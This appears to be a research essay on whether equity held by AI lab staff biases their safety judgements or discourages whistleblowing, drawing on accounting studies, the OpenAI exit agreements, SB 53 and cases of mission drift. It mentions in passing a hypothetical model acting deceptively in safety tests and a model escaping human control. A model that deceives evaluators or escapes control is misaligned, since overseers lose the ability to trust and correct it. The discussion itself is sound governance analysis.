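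Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied a problem closer to that of an AI lab in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Auditors are supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially, but the company pays them. The researchers linked participants to one side of a deal, then asked them to estimate the value of a company. Their estimates favoured that side, even when the estimates were private and participants earned money for accuracy. Their public and private estimates were similar, which suggests that they believed what they said.

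Safety tests can leave the same room for interpretation. Suppose a model behaves deceptively in 3 of 100 test runs. An engineer with a large shareholding might sincerely decide that the test was badly designed, while a colleague with no shares might see the result as a warning. The engineer would find 90 deceptive runs much harder to explain away. Equity is therefore most likely to distort judgement where the evidence is unclear, as it often is in AI safety.

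These were short exercises in which people played opposing roles, so they cannot show how large the bias would be after years at a company. The bias also affected both sides of the lawsuit, so researchers whose careers or funding depend on AI being dangerous could be biased in the opposite direction from employees with shares.

### A public discussion about Anthropic equity

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, for Anthropic, where he would help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that holding equity could make someone less inclined to push for decisions that might harm the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

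One reader asked why he would accept equity at all, since he might conclude from his work that a model was unsafe, and that conclusion could cost him a fortune. This raises the pay-design question of whether labs should pay people in such roles only in cash. The discussion that followed also includes rare first-hand accounts of whether equity affects employees' judgement.

An Anthropic employee who holds equity said it did not affect their decisions much. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity. They also said they did not notice the value of their shares influencing them when they argued inside the company for commercially costly measures.

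A critic answered that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions. The experiments support this. Hardly any of the Israeli investors connected the study with politics, yet the group's votes changed. The students who learned about self-serving bias still failed to correct for it. The employee's actions are better evidence than their introspection. Arguing for costly measures shows that equity does not always prevent people from putting safety first, but it doesn't show whether the employee would have argued more often, or for larger sacrifices, without the shares.

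The pledge reduces what the employee personally stands to gain, but they accepted that money promised to charity can still bias them. They argued that most of this bias would exist anyway, because colleagues with similar charitable goals hold far more equity than they do. If so, refusing their own shares would remove little of it. By the same argument, someone with no shares could also want the company's value to rise if they expected its employees to fund causes they cared about.

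The employee thought that friends, a high-status job and fear of hurting people's feelings distorted their judgement far more than money did. They guessed that a choice such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times the effect of money. The auditing experiments partly support this, since being linked to one side was enough to bias people's estimates. But the Israeli and English investors changed their views without joining a company or moving to a new city, so ownership can affect beliefs without social pressure at work. No study has directly compared the effects of ownership and social pressure.

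The effects of money and friends on people's beliefs would also be hard to separate at Anthropic, where an employee's friends at work probably own shares too. An employee who refused equity would still hear the opinions of colleagues who had accepted it. Another commenter agreed that friends may bias people more than money does, but concluded that employees should both refuse equity and plan how to resist the views of those around them.

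Carlsmith's reply separated two problems. Equity might bias someone's assessment of the risks, or it might lead them to favour a decision that is good for shareholders but bad for the world. The investment experiments mainly concern the first problem, because their stakes were too small to tempt many people into the second. An employee with millions of dollars at stake could understand the danger and still not want a delay that would cost them money.

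He decided to accept the equity for now, but said he might give it up later. He considered the good he could do by donating it, as well as his family, his security and the freedom to fund his own projects. He also pointed out that refusing equity would not remove every financial pressure, since an employee worried about losing their salary might still avoid making trouble.

One commenter suggested that equity could even make a cautious employee more persuasive inside the company, because someone who asks colleagues to accept a loss is easier to believe if they would share it. This only helps if the employee is still willing to ask.

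## Does equity keep employees quiet?

Companies that misreported their accounts gave ordinary staff unusually large grants of stock options, and those that gave the most were less likely to face a whistleblower. Options may discourage people from speaking up, but researchers disagree about whether this evidence shows it. OpenAI made the link explicit in its exit agreements. Until May 2024, it threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. American law now protects some warnings by lab employees, but it does not clearly protect their equity.

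### Silence without a change of belief

An employee can think a risk is serious and still say nothing. Equity gives them two reasons to stay quiet. A warning might lower the value of their shares, or the company might respond by taking equity away, most simply by dismissing them before it vests. A worried employee speaks up if:

value of warning > (holding × price fall) + (equity they could lose × chance of losing it)

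Suppose an employee would pay up to $500,000 to make a risk known. They hold $5 million in shares, including $3 million that has not vested and that they would lose if dismissed. They expect a warning to lower the share price by 1%, which would cost them $50,000. They also see a one-in-five chance of dismissal, which adds an expected cost of $600,000. They stay silent because the total, $650,000, is more than they would pay to make the risk known. If their job were safe, they would speak.

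Legal protection against dismissal would lead this employee to speak up, but it would not change the behavior of a colleague who, after years of owning shares, had come to believe there was nothing to warn about.

An anonymous survey could distinguish employees who are worried but stay silent from those who aren't worried. The silent employees would admit their worries, while the others would give the same reassuring answer they give in public, as people did in the auditing experiments.

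### Stock options at companies that misreported

The main evidence on employee silence comes from accounting research. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 American companies from 1996 to 2011 and measured the stock options each company granted to staff below senior executives.

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's shares |
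|---|---|
| Misreporting companies | 2.49% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with no whistleblowing allegation | 2.44% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblowing allegation | 1.37% |

The first figure, 2.49%, covers the time until the misreporting came to light, while the last two cover only the period of misreporting, which is probably why they do not average 2.49%. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, gives a much smaller gap of 14% between misreporting companies and others, perhaps after adjusting for other differences between them. Grants fell to 1.67% once the misreporting came to light, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*.

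Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving staff a reason to keep quiet. Stock options work well for this when companies grant them during a fraud. Suppose false accounts raise a share price from $40 to $50, and an employee then receives options with an exercise price of $50. If the fraud is exposed and the price returns to $40, the options are worth nothing unless the price recovers, while ordinary shares lose only a fifth of their value.

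In a reply in the same issue of the journal, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan (2016) called the study's evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and argued that other explanations remained open. One is that companies short of cash may be more likely both to distort their accounts and to pay staff in options. Another is that a company with an inflated share price can use options as a cheap form of pay. In either case, misreporting companies would grant more options even if nobody intended to buy silence.

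These alternatives explain the difference between misreporting and comparison companies better than the difference in whistleblowing. The whistleblowing result matters more for AI labs, because options could discourage warnings even if a lab granted them only to attract recruits. But it is based on few cases. Morris reports that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies. The targeted companies also granted fewer options than the comparison companies, so they may have been a different kind of business, for example in older industries or with more unionised staff.

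As Call and colleagues acknowledge, the sample is also limited to companies that got caught. A company whose large grants kept its fraud hidden would not appear in the data.

### Do options change how staff behave?

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, looked for a similar effect outside fraud cases. Earnings management means presenting results or arranging business to mislead people about how a company is doing, and it can be legal. In 9,508 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2016, they found more earnings management where ordinary staff held more options.

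The increase came from changes in how companies operated rather than from accounting judgements. Some offered customers overly generous credit to raise sales. Others made more goods than they could sell, which lowered the recorded cost of each unit. For example, a factory with fixed costs of $1 million that sells 10,000 units a year assigns $100 of fixed cost to each unit if it makes 10,000, but only $50 if it makes 20,000. Making 20,000 therefore reduces the cost recorded against the year's sales by $500,000 and raises reported profit by the same amount, even though the other 10,000 units are unsold.

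Production and sales staff can take part in this more easily than they can alter the accounts. Holderness and colleagues tested Sloan's two explanations on their own data and found that neither accounted for the result. But they could not tell whether staff or executives had started the practices, and they did not measure whether anyone kept quiet.

The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker in companies with more independent boards. If AI labs follow the same pattern, equity would distort behaviour most while a lab is small, and independent directors could reduce that effect.

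### When employees can't sell

Two experiments tested how the terms of an employee's equity affect their willingness to report fraud. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock, which the holder cannot sell until later, with unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report fraud when a large reward for reporting was available, but could make whistleblowing systems less effective when there was no such reward.

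Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has offered rewards for reporting financial misconduct. Lab employees who report a dangerous but legal AI system can expect no comparable reward, and most of their equity is hard to sell. Their situation is therefore closer to the one in which restricted stock discouraged reporting.

*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 participants that varied whether options would vest soon or much later, and whether the share price was above or below the exercise price. When options would vest soon, participants with valuable options were more willing to report wrongdoing than those whose options were worthless at the current price. This is the opposite of what we would expect if equity simply kept employees quiet. When vesting was distant, participants with worthless options were more willing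 to report.

Someone with valuable options may want to stop a fraud before it does more damage to the company, but they may also plan to sell their stock first. Half of the participants who held options said they would sell if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading. A lab employee under a lock-up could not sell, so their financial reason to stay quiet would be stronger than the experiment implies. The participants were also answering questions about an imaginary company, and people may be less willing to report a fraud where they actually work.

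### Why fraud is easier to recognise than AI risk

A safety researcher who thinks a new model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster has a harder time proving wrongdoing than an accountant who finds a fake $10 million sale. The accountant can point to the missing customer and the rule the company broke. The researcher has only an estimate, which colleagues can question in good faith, and releasing the model may be legal.

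A researcher who warns about an unlikely danger may never be able to show that they were right, whereas an auditor can eventually confirm a fraud. Even if the researcher were correct that a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there would be no disaster 19 times out of 20, and the warning would look like a false alarm.

Silence is easier to justify at an AI lab than in a case of accounting fraud. An accountant who hides a fake sale knows that something is wrong, but a researcher can decide that the evidence is not yet strong enough to risk a fortune over. Over time, the researcher may come to believe this excuse, and it would then be hard to tell whether equity had kept them quiet or changed their mind.

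The accounting studies may also overstate how much lab employees worry about the share price. Investors already know that many researchers consider AI dangerous, so an employee who repeats this, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic, probably costs shareholders little. Reporting that a specific model failed a safety test, or that managers ignored the result, could cost the company far more. Equity is therefore more likely to suppress specific disclosures than general warnings, and a lab whose staff talk freely about AI risk may still be hiding specific problems.

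### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox (2024) reported on May 17 that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Willison (2024) quotes the report's estimate that the equity was "likely worth millions of dollars".

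Under these terms, vested equity no longer made employees more independent, because those who held the most had the most to lose by speaking out.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. That put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Without the agreement, criticism that lowered the share price by 1% would have cost him about $20,000. By refusing to sign, he risked losing about a hundred times as much. He could not have known that OpenAI would back down, so his willingness to take that risk showed how much he valued the freedom to warn people.

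OpenAI told Vox it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Vox's sources understood this as a change of policy. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in a statement that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He said that the company had never used it, that he had not known about it, and that "it should never have been something we had in any documents". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the statement.

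On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). *OpenAI fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that outsiders could not confirm who had received the message, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

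OpenAI's threat to cancel equity could have worked without being carried out, because employees who signed to protect their shares would have kept quiet, leaving OpenAI no reason to cancel anything. Nobody has published how many people signed for this reason. Former employees' silence before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

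### What the law protects

California responded to part of this complaint with SB 53, an AI safety law that its governor signed in September 2025. The law bars labs from making or enforcing any contract that stops employees from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the authorities or to managers (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

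| Law | Status in late 2026 | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | All employees | Violations of the law, including SB 53 |
| SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks | Catastrophic risks, even if legal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | In force | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Shareholder fraud |
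| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Proposed | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of federal law and serious dangers to the public |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees may stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new and uncertain risk qualifies. It is also unclear whether the law protects employees outside a lab's safety team who report such risks.

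According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, but legislators removed that protection. The law applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have done so, so it was unclear whether the law protected Anthropic's staff.

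SB 53 has stronger provisions for reports made inside a company. The largest developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the board every quarter. But the law does not protect someone who takes a warning to a newspaper. A lab could still ask an employee to promise not to criticise it publicly, as long as the promise left them free to go to the authorities.

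New York's whistleblower law covers serious dangers to the public even if nobody has broken a law and only one person is at risk. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)).

Federal law has no equivalent for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for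 Congress to pass Grassley's proposal.

Anthropic became a public company in November 2026, so its employees can now also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they suffer retaliation for reporting that the company deceived shareholders. The Act could protect someone who reports a false statement to investors about safety tests, but not someone who reports a danger that the company has described honestly.

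### Does the law protect lost equity?

A dismissed whistleblower may recover lost equity, but this is not guaranteed. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly address equity. They think Grassley's proposal would probably let employees recover vested equity, and might let them recover unvested equity too. But courts have treated such losses as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages.

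An unlawfully dismissed employee's award could be millions of dollars larger if the court counts lost equity as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which the median pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose a lab unlawfully dismisses an engineer on that pay who has $3 million in unvested shares, a third of which would have vested within a year. The proposed federal law would award twice the pay the engineer had lost. If the engineer won after a year and the court counted only salary, the award would be about $557,000. If the court also counted the $1 million in shares that would have vested, the award would be about $2.6 million. Gitau and colleagues want the law to name equity explicitly so that employees don't have to depend on the court's interpretation.

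Getting the job back could be worth more than either award, because the employee's remaining shares could keep vesting. SB 53 lets a court order a lab to stop retaliating while a case continues. The state can fine a lab at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

The employee also has to show why the company acted. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. SB 53 makes such cases easier to bring, and the federal proposal would too. Under the proposal, an employee would need to show only that their report had contributed to the company's decision, and the company would then have to justify that decision.

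None of these laws compensates employees if a truthful warning lowers the share price, so an employee could lose money by speaking up even if the company treated them perfectly.

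## What happened when other mission-driven organisations became valuable?

Some organisations with a social purpose served it less well after they became valuable or passed to profit-seeking owners, but others did not. American hospitals that became for-profit companies made more money, and the evidence is mixed on whether more of their patients died. Two lenders to the poor, Compartamos in Mexico and SKS in India, faced accusations of exploiting borrowers after going public. The online marketplace Etsy abandoned much of its social programme two years after going public. Staff equity explains little of this. New owners, new managers or financial trouble usually explain it better, and nobody measured employees' values before and after.

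### How researchers measure mission drift

*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes two ways of combining business with a social purpose. In a differentiated organisation, one activity earns money and another serves the mission, as when a charity runs a shop to pay for a shelter. In an integrated organisation, a single activity does both, as when a bank lends to poor people at a profit. AI labs do some of each. Model sales pay for safety research, but the lab also has to make the model itself safe. Drift from the safety mission could therefore affect the research budget or the product.

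*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) links mission drift to how people perceive actions that seem inconsistent with an organisation's identity. Such actions can damage the organisation's reputation and weaken its supporters' commitment, but it may also need to take them to survive. If a lab dropped a safety promise, outsiders might not be able to tell whether it did so because the evidence had changed or for revenue.

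Most studies measure results rather than judge motives. Hospital studies count deaths and how many poor patients the hospital treats. Studies of lenders to the poor usually measure the average loan, because poorer people borrow less. But this average can mislead. If a lender with 100 loans of $200 adds 50 new borrowers with loans of $800, its average loan doubles to $400 even though it still serves every poor borrower it had before. None of these measures shows what employees would give up for the mission.

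### Hospitals that became companies

A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders and usually converts by selling itself to a company. Federal tax law requires the proceeds to go to another nonprofit purpose, so staff do not share in them. In 1985 the Hospital Corporation of America bought Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, for about $265 million, of which about $200 million went to a health foundation (Cutler and Horwitz 2000, *Converting Hospitals from Not-for-Profit to For-Profit Status*). Hospital conversions mostly show how new owners affect an organisation when its staff have not suddenly become wealthy, unlike the Finnish telephone conversions, which turned customers into shareholders.

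In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2002 and 2010 with similar hospitals that did not. Cutler (2014), in *Who Benefits From Health System Change?*, points out that the converting hospitals had been in serious financial trouble. Their margin on patient care was -6.6%, and it improved by 3.2 percentage points between two years before conversion and two years after, significantly more than at the comparison hospitals.

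Quality of care, nurse staffing and the proportion of poor patients showed no comparable change. Death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, changed by 0.1 points at the converting hospitals and 0.2 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014)). But the study did not cover which services the hospitals offered, and Cutler cites other research in which for-profit hospitals were more likely than nonprofits to avoid unprofitable services.

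An earlier study, *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002), had more worrying results. It examined elderly patients' hospital stays from 1984 to 1995. One to two years after a public or nonprofit hospital became for-profit, its patients were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission than patients admitted at least five years before the conversion. After three years, the risk had returned to its earlier level. The hospitals had cut staff and wages around the time of the conversion and later partly reversed the cuts, which fits the rise and fall in deaths. Deaths did not rise at for-profit hospitals that became public or nonprofit.

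The 9-point estimate is fragile. The sample included only about 200 admissions from the first two years after a conversion, so the increase amounts to about 18 deaths. A second method gave an increase of 12 points, which fell to 5 points after three years.

The pattern matches a prediction by Picone and colleagues, who expected profit-seeking owners to cut the kinds of care that outsiders find hardest to judge, such as planning for a patient's needs after they go home. Deaths within a year rose more than deaths within a month, which outsiders can more easily connect to the hospital. The one-month rise was only 3 points, which could be chance.

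### New owners or the profit motive?

Any change of owner can disrupt a hospital, even if the new owner does not seek profit. Profit margins also rose when hospitals converted to government ownership, according to *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* (2003). In *The Impact of Privatization* (2023), Duggan, Gupta and colleagues studied 258 public hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. They estimate that the privatizations led to about 920 additional deaths a year by the end of the period.

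In an earlier version of their paper, Duggan and colleagues found that the hospitals admitted about 15% fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, which usually pays hospitals less than other insurers do. Some of the new operators were nonprofits, and the data were too imprecise to show whether for-profit operators behaved differently. The hospitals had also been losing money before they changed hands.

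A mission can partly survive a sale if the buyer shares it. *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals bought by Catholic health systems became about 4 percentage points more likely to offer charity care, compared with hospitals that weren't bought. But Catholic and other buyers made similar cuts to costs and jobs.

The Wichita hospital, Wesley, is the closest parallel to staff equity. Columbia/HCA took it over in 1993 and offered local doctors a financial stake in the hospital so that they would send their patients only there, which a nonprofit cannot legally do. Cutler and Horwitz report that the plan fared poorly. Doctors were unhappy about cuts in nursing staff, and many moved part of their practice to a competing hospital.

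Some orthopaedic surgeons opened their own hospital. They probably did not act on principle alone, since the new hospital focused on well-paid routine operations and treated no Medicaid patients in its first year. The episode shows that an offer of equity does not always win over skilled staff who have other options.

Wesley's nonprofit competitors also changed, although they had no shareholders. Hospitals could collect more from Medicare by billing separately for rehabilitation, and after Wesley did this, two Catholic hospitals did the same. The number of rehabilitation beds at the three hospitals and their rehabilitation centres rose from 49 in 1985 to 160 in 1995. Competition can therefore spread a profitable practice to organisations whose staff own no equity.

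Staff may also keep their standards when their employer lowers its own. In a survey described in *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. Nurses at for-profit hospitals were also less likely to be confident that managers would fix safety problems. The survey compared different hospitals, so it cannot show whether a hospital's conversion to for-profit status changed anyone's views.

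### Compartamos and the fortunes made from small loans

Compartamos began in 1990 as a charity that made small loans to poor people in rural Mexico, and later became a company. In April 2007 its owners sold 30% of the shares to the public for about $450 million. *Social Entrepreneurship Banco Compartamos* (Baron, 2008) puts the bank's value at $1.53 billion. The shareholders had paid $6 million for their equity between 1998 and 2000, according to the financial writer Felix Salmon.

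Most of the gains went to organisations with a public purpose. Before the listing, the founding charity owned 39.2%, the nonprofit ACCION 18.1% and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, 10.6%. Directors and managers owned 23.7%, and other private investors owned the rest (*What would Leland Stanford do* (2007)).

Baron writes that executives received $150 million from the sale. If every shareholder had sold the same proportion, directors and managers would have received about $107 million, so Baron's figure may include what the other private investors received.

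The bank charged borrowers more than 100% a year in interest. CGAP, a research centre on finance for the poor, asked whether such rates and profits were defensible for a company with a social purpose. According to MicroCapital, CGAP estimated that 23.6% of the interest went to profit. Giving up all that profit would have lowered the rate on a 100% loan to about 76%. High costs therefore accounted for most of what borrowers paid, although the profit was still very large.

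Compartamos became highly profitable while nonprofits and development bodies owned two-thirds of it, before the listing made its profits famous. Ashta and Hudon's *To whom should we be fair?* traces the gains to the high interest rates and argues that fairness to one group with a stake in a company often disadvantages another.

MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance* warns that anyone can buy shares in a listed company, whatever their values, and that shareholders can overrule its managers. But the new shareholders at Compartamos held 30%, too little to outvote the existing owners.

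Equity could have influenced the managers long before the listing, since they owned nearly a quarter of a very profitable bank. But the nonprofit owners, whose staff did not stand to gain personally in the same way, also accepted the high rates. They may have believed that a profitable bank could attract enough investment to reach many more poor people. Without a record of what the managers thought before they owned shares, we cannot tell whether they sincerely held the same belief or adopted it because it made them rich.

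### SKS and the crisis in Andhra Pradesh

SKS also began as a nonprofit and became a company, raising about $350 million when it went public in August 2010. That October, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh restricted how lenders could collect small loans, after reports that heavily indebted borrowers had killed themselves. Many borrowers stopped repaying, and SKS shares eventually lost more than 90% of their value. In 2012 the Associated Press reported that an investigation commissioned by SKS had linked its employees to several of the deaths. The company denied that its staff were to blame.

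The listing came too late to have caused the lending boom, although the prospect of it may have encouraged SKS to grow quickly. Other lenders in the state had grown just as aggressively without listing. SKS's founder and senior managers held equity, but the loan officers who dealt with borrowers were paid partly according to how many they handled. These pay incentives explain the pressure on borrowers more directly than share ownership does.

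### Did lenders in general abandon the poor?

Compartamos and SKS became famous because they were extreme cases. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, looked for drift among 379 lenders in 74 countries, using data from 1998 to 2008. The average loan did not grow, although income per person in developing countries nearly doubled. Lending to groups and in rural areas increased, which also suggests that lenders were still reaching poor people. But fewer lenders gave priority to women.

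Mersland and Strøm used a model of a bank's profits to explain why loans might grow. Leaving out deposits and the risk of default, it comes to:

average loan = (profit per borrower + cost per borrower) ÷ lending margin

The lending margin is the difference between the interest rate a lender charges and the rate it pays for its own funds. Suppose the margin is 25%, and each borrower costs the lender $60 a year to serve. To earn $15 per borrower, the lender needs an average loan of $300. If its owners demand $40 per borrower, the average loan has to rise to $400, which favours better-off clients. But if the lender cuts its costs to $35 per borrower, it can earn the higher profit on loans of $300.

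The data supported both parts of this explanation. Lenders with higher profits per borrower made larger loans, but so did lenders with higher costs, and costs mattered more. Pressure for profit can therefore lead a lender away from poor borrowers, but greater efficiency can offset this effect.

These averages cover all kinds of lenders and could hide drift among those that commercialised fastest. *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) examined 600 lenders in 84 countries and found signs of drift among the fastest to commercialise, whose average loans grew because their mix of clients had changed. It used data from a single year, 2007, so it is weaker evidence of change over time. Neither study covered loan officers' values or whether staff owned shares.

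### Etsy after its shares fell

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, went public in April 2015 at $16 a share. It was then a certified B Corporation, a label for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. The shares closed at $30 on the first day but fell below $16 within months.

Etsy's growth had slowed by 2017, and investors were pressing it to cut costs. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, one of its members. The company cut more than a fifth of its staff that year and closed the team that oversaw its social and environmental work. In November it announced it would give up its B Corporation status, because keeping it would have required changing the company's legal form.

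Etsy's employees held equity, but it had not made them rich by the time the company changed course. In early May 2017 the shares were trading well below their $16 listing price, so exercising an option granted at that price would have lost money. A new chief executive and pressure from investors explain the changes better than employee wealth does. The case resembles the amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a company neglects its social aims even if many of its owners care about them.

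The job cuts could still have lowered the workforce's average commitment to Etsy's social work, if the company dismissed the people who cared most about it. The share price more than tripled by the end of 2018, which rewarded employees who had stayed and kept their stock. Surveys before and after that rise might have shown whether wealth made them more comfortable with the new priorities, but no such surveys are public.

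### Which lessons apply to AI labs?

| Organisation | Who held equity | Likely main cause of change |
|---|---|---|
| Converted hospitals | Mostly outside investors | New owners and earlier losses |
| Compartamos | Nonprofits, managers and private investors | A strategy of growth through profit |
| SKS | Investors, managers and some staff | Rapid growth and loan officers' incentives |
| Etsy | Investors and staff | Slow growth, investor pressure and a new chief executive |

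Owners may cut whatever outsiders cannot easily judge, and this is the hospital finding that applies most directly to AI labs. Customers quickly notice if a model is slow or unhelpful, but they cannot see that a lab spent two weeks testing it instead of six. Labs may also copy a competitor's shortcuts, as the Catholic hospitals in Wichita copied Wesley's billing. In that case, safety standards could fall even at a lab whose employees own no shares.

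Cases that involved financial trouble are less useful comparisons for AI labs. Many of the hospitals converted because they were losing money, and Etsy changed course after its share price had fallen, whereas Anthropic listed after a huge rise in its value. Leading labs do share the hospitals' need for capital, which was one reason OpenAI converted.

Lab researchers also have more power than most of the employees in these cases. Etsy could dismiss a fifth of its staff and recover, but a lab that lost a fifth of its best researchers might fall behind its competitors. Like the Wichita doctors, researchers could take their work elsewhere. New owners or managers would find it harder to change a lab's priorities against its researchers' wishes, so whether equity changes those wishes matters more at a lab than it did at Etsy.

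The amounts are also very different. Before the sale, Compartamos's directors and managers together owned shares worth about $363 million at the listing price. Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in equity at its offer price, more than 600 times as much, spread across thousands of people. The Compartamos group owned a larger share of its company, though, at 23.7% compared with about 15%. If equity affects people mainly through the size of their own fortune, these earlier cases would provide little evidence of its effect on lab employees.

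Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, lists selecting staff carefully and socialising them among the ways to resist drift. Both depend on leaders who still want to protect the mission, and leaders can change, as they did when Etsy's board replaced its chief executive. Anthropic has had more continuity than Etsy because its founders still run it. But founders also ran Compartamos throughout its rise, and there was still a dispute over its interest rates.

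Researchers could also track what AI labs do, as they did with hospitals and lenders. They could record how long each lab tests a new model before release and what share of its computing power goes to safety research. These records would show whether a lab's behaviour changed as its value rose, but isolating the effect of equity would still require data on what individual employees own and what they would sacrifice.

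## Did share value drive the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023?

Share value probably contributed to the revolt, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, about 96% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave. At the time, many of them were waiting to sell shares at almost three times the price of seven months earlier. Staff had other reasons to want Altman back, and later testimony supports several of these but does not show which mattered most.

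### The dismissal, the letter and the share sale

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit arm in which employees held equity in the form of profit units, which are rights to a share of future profits. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A sale that spring had valued it at $27 billion to $29 billion.

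On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned within hours. On Sunday they named Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that his company, OpenAI's largest investor, was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

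In their letter on Monday, employees demanded that the directors reinstate Altman and Brockman and then resign (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). The signatories said they might otherwise move to a new subsidiary of Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, one of two people the signatories had proposed as directors.

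The next table compares the progress of the letter and the share sale. Details of the sale come from The Information, Fortune (2023), the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

| Date | Signatures | Share sale at $86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | No letter yet | In its final stages, and expected to close as early as December |
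| November 18 | No letter yet | In doubt, then apparently safe by night as staff worked to bring Altman back |
| November 20 | 505 in the first leaked copy, more than 700 by evening | Not yet paid for, though Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman would return |
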